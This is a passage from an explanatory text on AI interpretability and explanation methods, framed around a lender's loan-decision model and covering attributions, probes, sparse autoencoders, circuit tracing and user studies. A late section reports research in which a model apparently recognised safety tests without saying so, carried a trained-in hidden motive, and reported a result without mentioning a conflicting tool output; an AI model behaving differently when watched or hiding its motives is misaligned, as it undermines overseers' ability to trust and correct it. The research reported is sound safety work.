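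Correlated features can also make attributions unstable. Income and the debt-to-income ratio carry much of the same information, so a model trained from one random starting point may rely mainly on income and another mainly on the ratio. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that no overall ranking of such features can at once be faithful to each model, stable when the lender retrains, and complete, meaning that it always places one feature above the other. A computer checked the proof. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

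One recommendation is to average SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and report a tie where no clear order emerges. This suits a scientist who wants to know what matters in the data, but suits an applicant who was refused a loan less well, because only one of those models made the decision. The applicant might still want to know that the main reason given in their refusal letter could have been different if the lender had retrained its model.

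Recent tests suggest that attributions contain real but limited information. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) measured faithfulness with a rank correlation, on which random attributions score about 0 and a perfect match scores 1. SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71 on house prices, but only 0.29 and 0.31 on wine quality, where the features are correlated. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to features inside a network and compared its scores with the effects of changing those features. Most of the links it tested between the scores and the effects were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Attributions are therefore more useful for choosing what to test than for establishing why a model made a decision.

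### Influence functions

A model's weights come from its training data, so someone might also ask which past borrowers led the lender to refuse this applicant. The direct test is to remove one borrower from the data, retrain the model and see whether the applicant's score changes. Testing each of 40,000 borrowers this way would take 40,000 rounds of training.

An influence function estimates the result without retraining. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted it to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, published in 2017. Training finds the weights θ that minimise the average error, or loss, over n examples. Removing example z changes the weights by approximately

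(1/n) × H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The gradient of the loss on the training example z, ∇L(z, θ), shows how that example was influencing the weights. The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the average loss curves around θ, and so how much the loss on the other examples would rise if the weights changed. Multiplying the estimated change in the weights by the gradient of the loss on a new case gives the estimated effect on the loss for that case.

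A model with one weight, which predicts the same number of missed payments for everyone, shows how the approximation works. Three past borrowers missed 0, 1 and 5 payments, so the weight that minimises the squared error is their average, 2. The influence function estimates that removing the third borrower would change the weight by (2 − 5) ÷ 3 = −1. The true change is −1.5, since the average of 0 and 1 is 0.5. With 1,000 borrowers and the same average, the estimate for removing a borrower who missed 5 payments would be −0.003 and the true change −0.003003. The method works well when each example has little effect and the loss has a single lowest point.

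Neural networks break the second condition, and developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. Juhan Bae and colleagues showed in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) that the estimates often match the results of actual retraining poorly. They better approximate how the finished network would change if someone adjusted it to fit one example less well while keeping its weights and other predictions close to what they were. The estimates are still useful for finding suspicious data. If the lender had mistakenly recorded a borrower as a defaulter, the record might have an unusually strong influence, and staff could check it. But that influence would not establish that the network would have approved the applicant if the record had never existed.

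### Tracing a language model's output to its training text

For a model with billions of weights, the Hessian is far too large to compute. Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used an approximation to study models with up to 52 billion weights in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). The most influential passages often just shared words with the output in small models, but tended to share its theme in the largest ones. The influence of a passage fell almost to zero when the researchers reversed the order of its key phrases, which suggests that a model that has read "A is B" may not have learned "B is A".

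Searching for matching text is much faster. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds long passages in a response from one of the institute's language models that appear word for word in that model's training data. It searches trillions of words and word fragments within seconds and links each match to its source. If a model that assessed loan applications wrote that people with gaps in their employment rarely repay, a lender could check whether the sentence came from a study or a web forum.

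A match between a response and a training document shows that the text was in the training data, not that it caused the response. The model might have written the same sentence without that document, and it can absorb an idea from many pages that share no wording with its response. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Tyler Chang and colleagues compared ordinary keyword search with their own influence method, using a model with 8 billion weights. Keyword search was better at finding passages that stated a fact, while the influence method was better at finding passages that affected whether the model produced it. The passages that best support an answer are often different from those that led the model to give it, although the two overlapped more as models grew.

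Both approaches require access to the training data, and influence functions also require the weights. Since most large developers keep their data secret, outsiders can trace outputs to training examples for a few open models but not for the commercial systems most people use.

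## Analysing the inside of a neural network

Anyone who has a neural network's weights can record its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what these numbers represent and how the network uses them to reach its output. Most of this research now concerns language models, which split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and produce thousands of activations for every token at every layer.

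### Probes

Suppose the lender uses a language model to read applicants' letters and recommend a decision. The letters don't mention the applicant's sex, but the lender wants to know whether the model picks it up from other clues. An engineer can run the model on letters from 1,000 people whose sex the lender knows, record the activations at one layer, and train a small classifier to predict sex from them. Such a classifier is a probe, and it is usually just a weighted sum:

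probability = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights that the probe learns, and w · h is the weighted sum. The constant b shifts the total, and σ turns it into a number between 0 and 1. Training the probe doesn't change the language model's own weights. If half of the new letters come from women and the probe classifies 90% of the new letters correctly, the activations contain information about the writer's sex.

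A flexible probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang tested for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) by giving words random labels, which no language model could already have learned. Some probes did well on these too, so high accuracy on a real task means little unless the same probe does much worse on random labels.

Even if the activations contain the information, the model may ignore it. To test this, the engineer can remove the information and let the model finish. If w has length 1, this means subtracting (w · h) × w from h. For example, with only two activations, h = (2, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), the weighted sum is 2 and the new activations are (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). Their weighted sum is zero, so this probe can no longer detect anything. If the model's recommendation changes, the model was using something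 that the probe had found.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello without showing it a board. Using probes, they could still work out from the model's activations which squares held which colour. When they altered the activations so that the probes detected a different colour on one square, the model's predictions of legal moves changed to fit the altered board.

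### Concept vectors

Been Kim and colleagues (2018) used a similar idea to measure how much a concept matters to a network's decisions, in a method called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). To find out whether stripes matter when an image classifier recognises zebras, a researcher would:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and record the network's activations for both at one layer.
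2. Train a probe to tell the two sets apart. Its weights form the concept vector v, the direction in which activations move when a picture has stripes.
3. For each picture of a zebra, calculate how the zebra score would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction, which is the gradient of the score multiplied by v.
4. Report the share of zebra pictures for which the score would rise.

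A result of 0.9 means that a little more stripiness would raise the zebra score for 90% of the pictures. Any two sets of pictures give some direction, so the researcher repeats the procedure with many random sets and keeps the result only if it clearly differs from the random results.

In one of the paper's examples, a network that graded diabetic eye disease often mistook mild cases for moderate ones. Kim and colleagues found that a sign doctors associate with moderate disease also raised the network's score for mild disease, which gave doctors something specific to correct. But TCAV calculates only the effect of a tiny change in the activations, so it has the same weakness as other gradient methods when a network's output levels off or reverses. Someone also has to think of the concept and collect examples of it.

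### Why single units mix meanings

It would be easier to read a network one unit at a time and note what each unit responds to. Unfortunately, many units seem to respond to unrelated things. A famous unit in an early image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network has to represent more concepts than it has units and therefore spreads each concept over several of them. Two units can hold three concepts, for example:

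| Concept in the letter | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular salary | 1 | 0 |
| Missed payment | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Large debt | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Unit 1 changes with all three concepts, so its value means little by itself. A later layer can still detect a missed payment by multiplying the two activations by −0.5 and 0.87, adding the results and turning negative totals into zero. A missed payment alone gives 1, while a salary or a large debt alone gives −0.5, which becomes zero. But if a letter mentions both a missed payment and a large debt, the activations add up to (−1, 0), and the tests for the two concepts each give only 0.5 instead of 1. The arrangement therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together.

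### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to undo this mixing without knowing the concepts in advance. It converts the activations h from one layer into a much longer list of numbers, a, and then tries to rebuild h from that list:

a = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂a + b₂

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and W₁, b₁, W₂ and b₂ are weights that the autoencoder learns. Each number in a is the value of one latent. (Many papers use the word "feature" for a latent, although it is not an item of input like income.) Training minimises

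‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the real and rebuilt activations. The second is a sparsity penalty, which encourages the autoencoder to describe each input with only a few latents above zero. With one latent for each concept in the table, it could describe a letter about a missed payment with a single number.

The penalty also makes concepts look weaker than they are. If the correct value for the missed-payment latent is 1, training minimises (1 − a)² + λa, which gives a = 1 − λ/2, or 0.9 when λ is 0.2. Newer designs use other penalties to reduce this effect.

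Researchers work out what a latent represents by looking at the texts in which it is most active. They can then change its value, rebuild the activations and let the language model continue. For *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. One latent was most active in passages about the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers set this latent to ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge.

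On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the rebuilt activations captured at least 65% of the variation in the real ones. Losing the rest can make a model's predictions much worse. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) estimates that a language model that has to use the rebuilt activations from a good autoencoder at one layer usually predicts text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Researchers at OpenAI had reported a similar figure, 10%, for GPT-4. These figures are rough because, as Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied to Bushnaq, it is difficult to convert a loss of accuracy into computing power.

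### Sparse autoencoders compared with simple probes

If a sparse autoencoder's latents correspond to the concepts a network uses, they should make good detectors. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025) by trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. An ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompts it had not been trained on. Probes limited to a few latents were clearly worse on the new kinds of prompts, and the team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

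Two other studies from 2025 came to similar conclusions. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared the methods on 113 classification tasks, including versions with few examples or incorrect labels, where they expected autoencoders to help. Latents sometimes did better on a particular task, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results. In *AxBench*, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues found that autoencoders were worse at detecting concepts than simply subtracting the average activations for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. Of the ways they tested to make a model write about a concept, asking it to do so worked best.

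Probes had an advantage in these comparisons because the researchers already knew what to look for and had labelled examples. An autoencoder can reveal a concept that nobody thought of. But a lender worried about sex discrimination knows what to look for, and a probe would probably be more accurate and cost the lender less money.

### Circuit tracing

Finding a concept in the activations doesn't explain how the network got from its input to its answer. For that, researchers look for circuits, groups of connected parts that together produce a behaviour. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, start with a prompt and the token that the model produced next, and end with an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps in between. Language models alternate between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and layers called MLPs, which process each token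 separately. The method deals mainly with the MLPs:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. It has latents and a sparsity penalty, as an autoencoder does, but it learns to reproduce the output of the MLPs. A latent can contribute to its own layer and every later one.
2. Put the transcoder in place of the MLPs. For the chosen prompt, add back whatever it gets wrong and keep the attention pattern fixed, so that the output exactly matches the original model's.
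3. Draw an arrow from each active latent to each later one that it affects directly. The arrow's strength is the first latent's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection, and the arrows into a latent add up to its value before the threshold.
4. Delete the parts that have little influence on the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the latents in the graph and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour.
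5. Label the remaining latents by hand and group those that play the same role.

The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, because the transcoder may produce the same output in a different way. Ameisen and colleagues therefore suppress a group of latents in the original model and check whether the later latents and the output change as the graph predicts.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

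Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=", and it correctly answered 95. Their graph of the model's computation shows two main routes from the numbers to the answer.

One route handles the last digits. Latents for numbers that end in 6 and latents for numbers that end in 9 activate a latent for "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9", which in turn activates latents for sums that end in 5. In the other route, latents for the approximate size of each number together activate latents for sums of about 92. Both routes then help activate latents for sums that end in 95. The approximate sum rules out 85 and the last digit rules out 94, so Claude gets the right answer although neither route calculates it alone.

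The step that combines 6 and 9 is necessary because a single latent can only add up its inputs and apply a threshold. Suppose a latent for "the sum is 5" were active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so that its totals for both were above the threshold. 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four numbers, so their totals add up to the same amount as the first two, and at least one of them must also be above the threshold. The latent would then be active for a sum of 4 or 6. Claude therefore needs latents for particular pairs of digits, much like the entries in an addition table.

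To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of one group of latents at a time. Suppressing "ends in 6" shut down the last-digit route and left the size route mostly intact. Claude then answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the wrong last digit. The results don't support the explanation that Claude got the 8 by using the 9 twice (9 + 9 = 18), because the same reasoning predicts 92 when "ends in 9" is suppressed, and Claude answered 91. Suppressing the latents for approximate size disrupted the size route but didn't affect the last digits. These results are good evidence for two separate routes, but weaker evidence for the details.

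The same types of latents appeared when the researchers tried every sum from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99. A smaller model with 18 layers used 2,931 latents prominently for these sums, which suggests how much a full account of even simple arithmetic would have to cover. When researchers on the same team asked Claude how it had added the numbers, it described carrying the 1, the method children learn at school. A model's account of itself can therefore be quite different from what a graph shows.

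### How much of a model these graphs capture

Without the corrections in step 2, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model produced the same next token as the original model in 50% of cases. The test used only tokens the original model had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easier text would have given a higher figure. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million latents had a reconstruction error of 21.7% and used an average of 235 latents per token. In one example graph for the 18-layer model, about 61% of the influence on the output ran from the prompt through latents, and the rest involved the transcoder's errors, which nobody can label.

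The graphs predict the effects of interventions fairly well. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one latent on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first latent from the real model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect match. When they made the same change in the original model and in the version with the transcoder, the effects were similar one layer later but increasingly different after that.

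The graph omits some of the original model's workings. In one example, the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" seemed to start a series of steps in which latents for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthened each other. The cross-layer transcoder merged the repeated steps, which made the graph easier to read but hid this interaction. The graphs also don't show why the attention layers move information from one token to another. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. The published examples, including the addition circuit, are therefore better than an engineer should expect for a random loan decision.

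### Translating activations into text

Latents and graphs take a lot of expert work to interpret, so researchers have looked for ways to turn activations directly into words. A simple method, the logit lens, applies the model's final step, which normally picks the next token, to activations from a middle layer. This gives a list of tokens that the model seems likely to produce. The Jacobian lens does the same, but first adjusts the activations for the average effect of the layers in between. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that discards groups of activations that produce poor results. In their preliminary tests, this version was better at showing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

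Other methods produce whole sentences. *LatentQA* trained a language model to answer open-ended questions about activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained models on a wider range of such tasks. An oracle is a lightly retrained copy of the model it examines. An engineer inserts activations from a loan letter into the oracle's prompt and asks a question, such as "Is the applicant a woman?" On tests of finding what researchers had hidden in a model, oracles matched or outperformed the best existing methods. However, researchers can train oracles only on questions they already know the answers to. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, so a concept may be present in the activations even if an oracle doesn't mention it.

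Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoided the need for known answers. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two copies of the language model. The first, the verbaliser, turns a list of activations h into a short text z. The second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activations from the text alone. Researchers train both to minimise

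average of ‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

This is the same as the reconstruction term of a sparse autoencoder, except that a few paragraphs of English replace the latents. If always guessing the average activations gave an error of 1.0 and the NLA had an error of 0.3, the NLA would explain 70% of the variation. The NLAs in the study explained 60–80% of the variation, up from 30–40% after an initial stage in which they learned to summarise text.

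The objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable, so the two copies could have developed a private code. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the texts, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information.

The researchers also tested the texts by intervening on Claude Opus 4.6 as it completed a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it". The NLA's text for the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made similar edits to other words, used the reconstructor to convert both versions into activations, and added the difference to Claude's activations. About half the time, Claude no longer used "rabbit", and in most of those cases its line ended in "mouse" or "house".

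Adding "mouse" to the text might simply have made Claude more likely to write that word. A second experiment avoided this problem by using an edit that introduced no numbers. Claude had to give an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and altered the activations to match. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of the same kind.

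The texts also contain false statements. For the rhyme, one text included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the prompt. Statements were more often correct when they described general themes rather than specific details, or when they recurred over several tokens. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could establish this only for statements about the prompt, because nobody can directly check a statement about what the model was planning or suspected.

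It therefore makes sense to use the NLA's texts as leads. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the texts repeatedly described the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers looked for a cause and found training examples in which someone had translated only the question into English. In another case, a faulty tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's texts suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this.

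Developers also want to know whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a safety test. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), NLA texts showed signs that Claude recognised the test in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions during coding, although Claude never mentioned this in its written reasoning. The figure was below 1% for ordinary conversations. Anthropic also had automated auditors look for a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. The auditors found it 12–15% of the time with an NLA, compared with less than 3% with other tools. NLAs take a lot of computation, because they generate hundreds of tokens for every list of activations, so a developer can't run them on everything a model does.

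### Complete explanation or practical tools

Many researchers entered this field hoping to describe a network's workings completely, as a programmer might recover the source code of a finished program. Large teams have since moved away from that goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) wrote that Google DeepMind's team was disappointed by progress towards it, and that most existing techniques worked poorly on large models that reason at length and act on their own. Nanda also said in an interview with Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. The team now picks a practical task, such as finding a model's hidden goal, and starts with the simplest methods, including probes and reading the model's written reasoning, turning to complex methods only if these fail.

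Anthropic's team made a similar change, moving from trying to understand networks fully to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, December 2026). One reason is that newer models can do more without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write reveals less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Another reason is that developers need to investigate real incidents, such as attacks by AI systems on other people's computers. Lindsey regards translating activations into text as tractable, and Anthropic already uses tools that do this in its monitoring, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

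Critics worry that this approach will produce useful tools without much understanding. The blog post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if researchers judge methods only by their results on practical tasks, the methods that score well will survive, whether or not they explain anything. It gives NLAs as an example, because nobody can trace a particular statement to the part of the activations that led to it, and the verbaliser may invent the reasoning that someone wants to monitor. This is a fair criticism of NLAs as explanations, but a less convincing reason to avoid practical tests. Without such tests, researchers took years to discover that sparse autoencoders often did no better than probes.

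Others think the field gave up on complete explanation too early. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers were wrong to blame superposition for units with mixed meanings. In the image classifier where they first studied the problem, almost no units in the last layer made sense. After improvements to the network's design that left its size and training data unchanged, 99–100% did. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and colleagues at the company Goodfire looked separately at what makes each unit's activation positive or negative. They estimate that about 90% of these cases have one main role, 7% have two related roles, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many units that seem to have several roles started with one and extended it, like a unit that first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself".

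If this is right, researchers can study a network's own units and avoid the errors that autoencoders and transcoders introduce. But Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what researchers count as one role and how much weight they give to weak activations. The blog post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises Goodfire's work but points out that interpretability was also supposed to help people anticipate problems in unfamiliar situations. A label that fits a unit on ordinary text may not hold on the unusual prompts that cause trouble. Labels for single units also don't explain how thousands of units combine to produce a decision, which was the hard part even for the sum 36 + 59.

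### Who can use these methods

All these methods require access to a network's activations, and testing the results requires changing those activations. Developers can do both, and so can auditors if the developer cooperates or has published the weights. A lender that pays to use a commercial model over the internet usually cannot, so it would have to rely on the developer's analysis.

People affected by decisions may benefit indirectly when engineers use these methods to correct a model. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks had language models decide which job applicants to interview. When the prompts included realistic details about the company, interview rates differed by up to 12% between similar candidates of different races or sexes, even when the prompts included instructions not to discriminate. They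 then found the directions in the activations that corresponded to race and sex, and neutralised them while the models ran, which reduced the differences to less than 2.5% in every case. A lender with access to its model's weights could try the same approach.

These methods offer much less to an applicant who wants to understand a refusal. An applicant told that a latent for "financial difficulty" was active would still not know which sentence in their letter had activated it, whether the model had interpreted that sentence correctly, or whether the decision would have been different without it. The lender could answer the last question by deleting the sentence and running the model again, without looking at any activations. A text from an NLA would be easier to read than a list of latents, but it might include an invented detail about the model's reasoning that the applicant could not detect.

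## What explanations change in the people who receive them

Researchers who test explanations on people have to distinguish four outcomes: whether people like an explanation, whether they understand the system better, whether they trust it more, and whether they make better decisions. For example, a refused loan applicant might like the lender's explanation without understanding the model, or understand the model and still accept a mistaken decision. Few researchers run such tests. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 count in which only 7% of papers proposing a way to generate counterfactual explanations tested it on people.

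### Computed scores and people's ratings

Most of these papers judge counterfactuals by computed measures instead, such as how few features they change. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven such measures with the opinions of 167 people. The researchers generated 85 counterfactuals for a model's predictions about whether mushrooms were poisonous, how obese people were and whether patients had heart disease. Each participant saw 12 counterfactuals and answered whether each prediction seemed accurate and whether its explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Answers to the five questions were correlated, so the researchers averaged them into one score.

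Six of the seven measures had almost no correlation with this score (less than 0.1). The exception was the "trust score", which is higher when the altered case is much closer to real cases in its new class than to cases in any other class. It doesn't measure people's trust. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.307, so it accounted for about 9% of the variation in them. Combining the measures didn't help much. The researchers tried all 127 combinations with five types of model, and even the best type predicted ratings less accurately, on average, than guessing the average rating every time.

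Liedeker and colleagues concluded that people preferred few, small changes in explanations about mushrooms, but more comprehensive ones in explanations about obesity. This conclusion is uncertain because the rating scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and the paper doesn't mention reversing it before calculating the correlations. If the researchers did not reverse it, people's preferences were the opposite of those reported. Either way, the measures match the ratings only weakly, perhaps partly because the raters often disagreed with one another, which limits how well any formula could match their ratings. The study also had at most 30 counterfactuals per dataset, so it could reliably detect only large correlations within each one.

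A lender therefore can't assume that applicants will like the counterfactual with the best computed scores. But nobody in this study had to use an explanation, and none of the predictions were about the participants themselves. An applicant might give a low rating to the explanation that they need another £8,000 of income, but still find it useful.

### Learning how a system behaves

A single counterfactual gives one point at which the decision would change. Röber and colleagues tested whether people learn more from ranges. In the lender's case, a range might be "an income of £38,000 to £50,000, with debts of up to £10,000, would have led to approval". In their experiment, 236 participants estimated house prices with help from an AI system. One group got no explanations, another got scores for the importance of each feature, a third got ordinary counterfactuals and a fourth got counterfactuals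 with ranges.

The experiment had three parts:

1. Participants saw a house's details, the AI's predicted price and any explanation, and estimated the true price. Only the group with ranges made significantly smaller errors than the group without explanations.
2. Participants saw only the details, and estimated both the true price and what the AI would predict. The groups did not differ significantly.
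3. Participants chose whether to rely on the AI or on themselves. The group with ranges chose the AI significantly more often than the group without explanations, but not when the researchers hid three of the ten features.

The second part is the most direct test of understanding, because people who understood the AI should have been able to predict its output. The first part mixes understanding with trust, because someone could improve their estimate just by moving it closer to the AI's. Relying on the AI was sensible in this experiment, since participants tended to make larger errors on their own.

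Röber and colleagues found no significant differences between the types of explanation, although they describe ranges as clearly superior to the others. In the first part, the estimated reduction in error was 0.16 for ranges, 0.12 for ordinary counterfactuals and 0.10 for importance scores, in the units of their statistical model. The reduction for ranges was statistically significant and the reduction for ordinary counterfactuals narrowly missed significance, but that doesn't show that ranges are better than counterfactuals.

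Earlier studies of ordinary counterfactuals had mixed results too. According to Röber and colleagues, people consistently reported that such explanations were useful or satisfying, but only some studies found that people did better on tests of what they had learned.

Some of the more encouraging results come from the Alien Zoo, an online game that *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl and colleagues, 2022) introduced. Players feed a pack of aliens by choosing a combination of plants, without knowing which are nutritious. A model then makes the pack grow or shrink. Every few rounds, players see a summary of their choices, and some also see a counterfactual, which is a different combination that would have worked better. Players without counterfactuals learned so little in the first experiment that the researchers ran a second with simpler rules. Counterfactuals improved players' performance, which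 is good evidence that people can learn from them when they have many attempts and see the result of each one, unlike an applicant who gets a single refusal letter.

*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) later used the same game to compare two groups. One got the closest counterfactuals, and the other got counterfactuals that the program had kept similar to real data. People learned more from the closest ones, although the two groups gave similar answers in a survey about their experience. Realistic counterfactuals may change several plants at once, which makes it harder to tell which one mattered. The participants were learning a rule, and nobody has prior knowledge of what aliens eat, so the result doesn't show that a lender should ignore realism when it gives advice.

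### Following advice, whether right or wrong

Most experiments put participants in the position of the loan officer, not the applicant. They get advice from an AI system, with or without an explanation, and make the final decision. A good explanation should make them more likely to accept correct advice and less likely to accept wrong advice.

In the experiments reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 3,800 people to predict the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some participants could see the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. People who saw the weights of a model with two features understood it better, as measured by how well they could predict its output. But they did not follow its advice more closely, and seeing the weights made people worse at noticing the model's large mistakes.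 The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge whether reviews of beer and books were positive, and to answer questions from a law-school entrance exam, with advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as the participants. The advice improved people's accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

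Newer experiments often find something similar. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in ordinary language raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that they overrode fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a drop that could be due to chance. The paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad, because the effect on following advice did not differ significantly between correct and wrong advice.

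These figures show how explanations can improve results without improving judgement. Suppose an AI system is right in 80 of 100 cases. With explanations, people would follow correct advice about 60 times instead of 56 and override wrong advice about 7.5 times instead of 8, so they would get about 3.5 more cases right. If the system were right in only 20 cases, the same changes in behaviour would lead them to gain about one correct decision by following good advice and lose nearly two by accepting bad advice. These calculations assume that the small drop in overriding is real. A lender that tested explanations only with an accurate model could therefore conclude that they had improved people's judgement when they had only made people more likely to follow the model's advice.

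*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) makes the same criticism of a group of earlier studies. Explanations in those studies improved people's decisions, but never beyond what the AI achieved alone, so the participants may simply have trusted the AI more. If explanations only increase trust, a person who signs off on the decisions provides little oversight.

### What the meta-analyses found

Recent meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, show that explanations improve decisions only slightly on average. These analyses mostly measure how well people perform, so they can't directly show whether explanations make people more or less likely to accept wrong advice.

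*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles on tasks in which people sort cases into classes. People who got AI advice with explanations did better than people who got no help, by 0.52 standard deviations. Most of this gain came from the advice, since people who got explanations did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who got the same kind of advice without them, based on about 7,700 participants. With a difference of that size, the average person with explanations would do better than about 54% of people who got only the advice, where 50% would mean no effect.

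Even this figure may be too high. The gain was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, for example because of how they assigned people to groups, but only 0.05 in studies with a low risk, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Haag also compared types of explanation and estimated the gain at 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but the differences were not significant. So there is no evidence that counterfactuals help people classify cases more accurately, though that was never their main purpose, and the refused applicant doesn't have to classify anyone.

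Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed 106 experiments and also found that explanations made no significant difference. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The result depended more on whether people or the AI were better at the task. In one set of experiments, people classified 81% of bird photos correctly, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

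A newer analysis by the same three researchers, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), seems to contradict this. They had AI agents collect and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, and found that people gained more from AI help when the AI gave an explanation. These gains were measured against people working without AI, so explanations could produce this result just by persuading people to follow a system that was better than they were. The experiments with explanations may also have differed from the rest in other ways. The researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory and say that it doesn't establish causes.

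### When explanations help people catch mistakes

Checking an explanation takes effort, and people may skip it if they expect to gain little. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) tested this idea in five studies, in which 731 participants solved mazes with a simulated AI. How often they accepted wrong answers depended on the difficulty of the maze and of the explanation, and on the money on offer. In some conditions, explanations made these errors less frequent. The results suggest that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, whereas earlier researchers had often blamed such errors on fixed biases in human thinking. A lender might therefore get better checks from its staff by giving them more time, rewarding them for finding errors, or making explanations quicker to verify.

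*In Search of Verifiability* argues that explanations improve decisions only if they let people verify the AI's advice, which most explanations don't do. Mazes suit explanations particularly well, because anyone can follow a suggested route and see whether it hits a wall. A loan officer who reads that income lowered an applicant's score by 0.5 can't tell from this whether the applicant will repay. If the officer reads instead that the applicant missed a payment in March, they can ask for the bank records to check.

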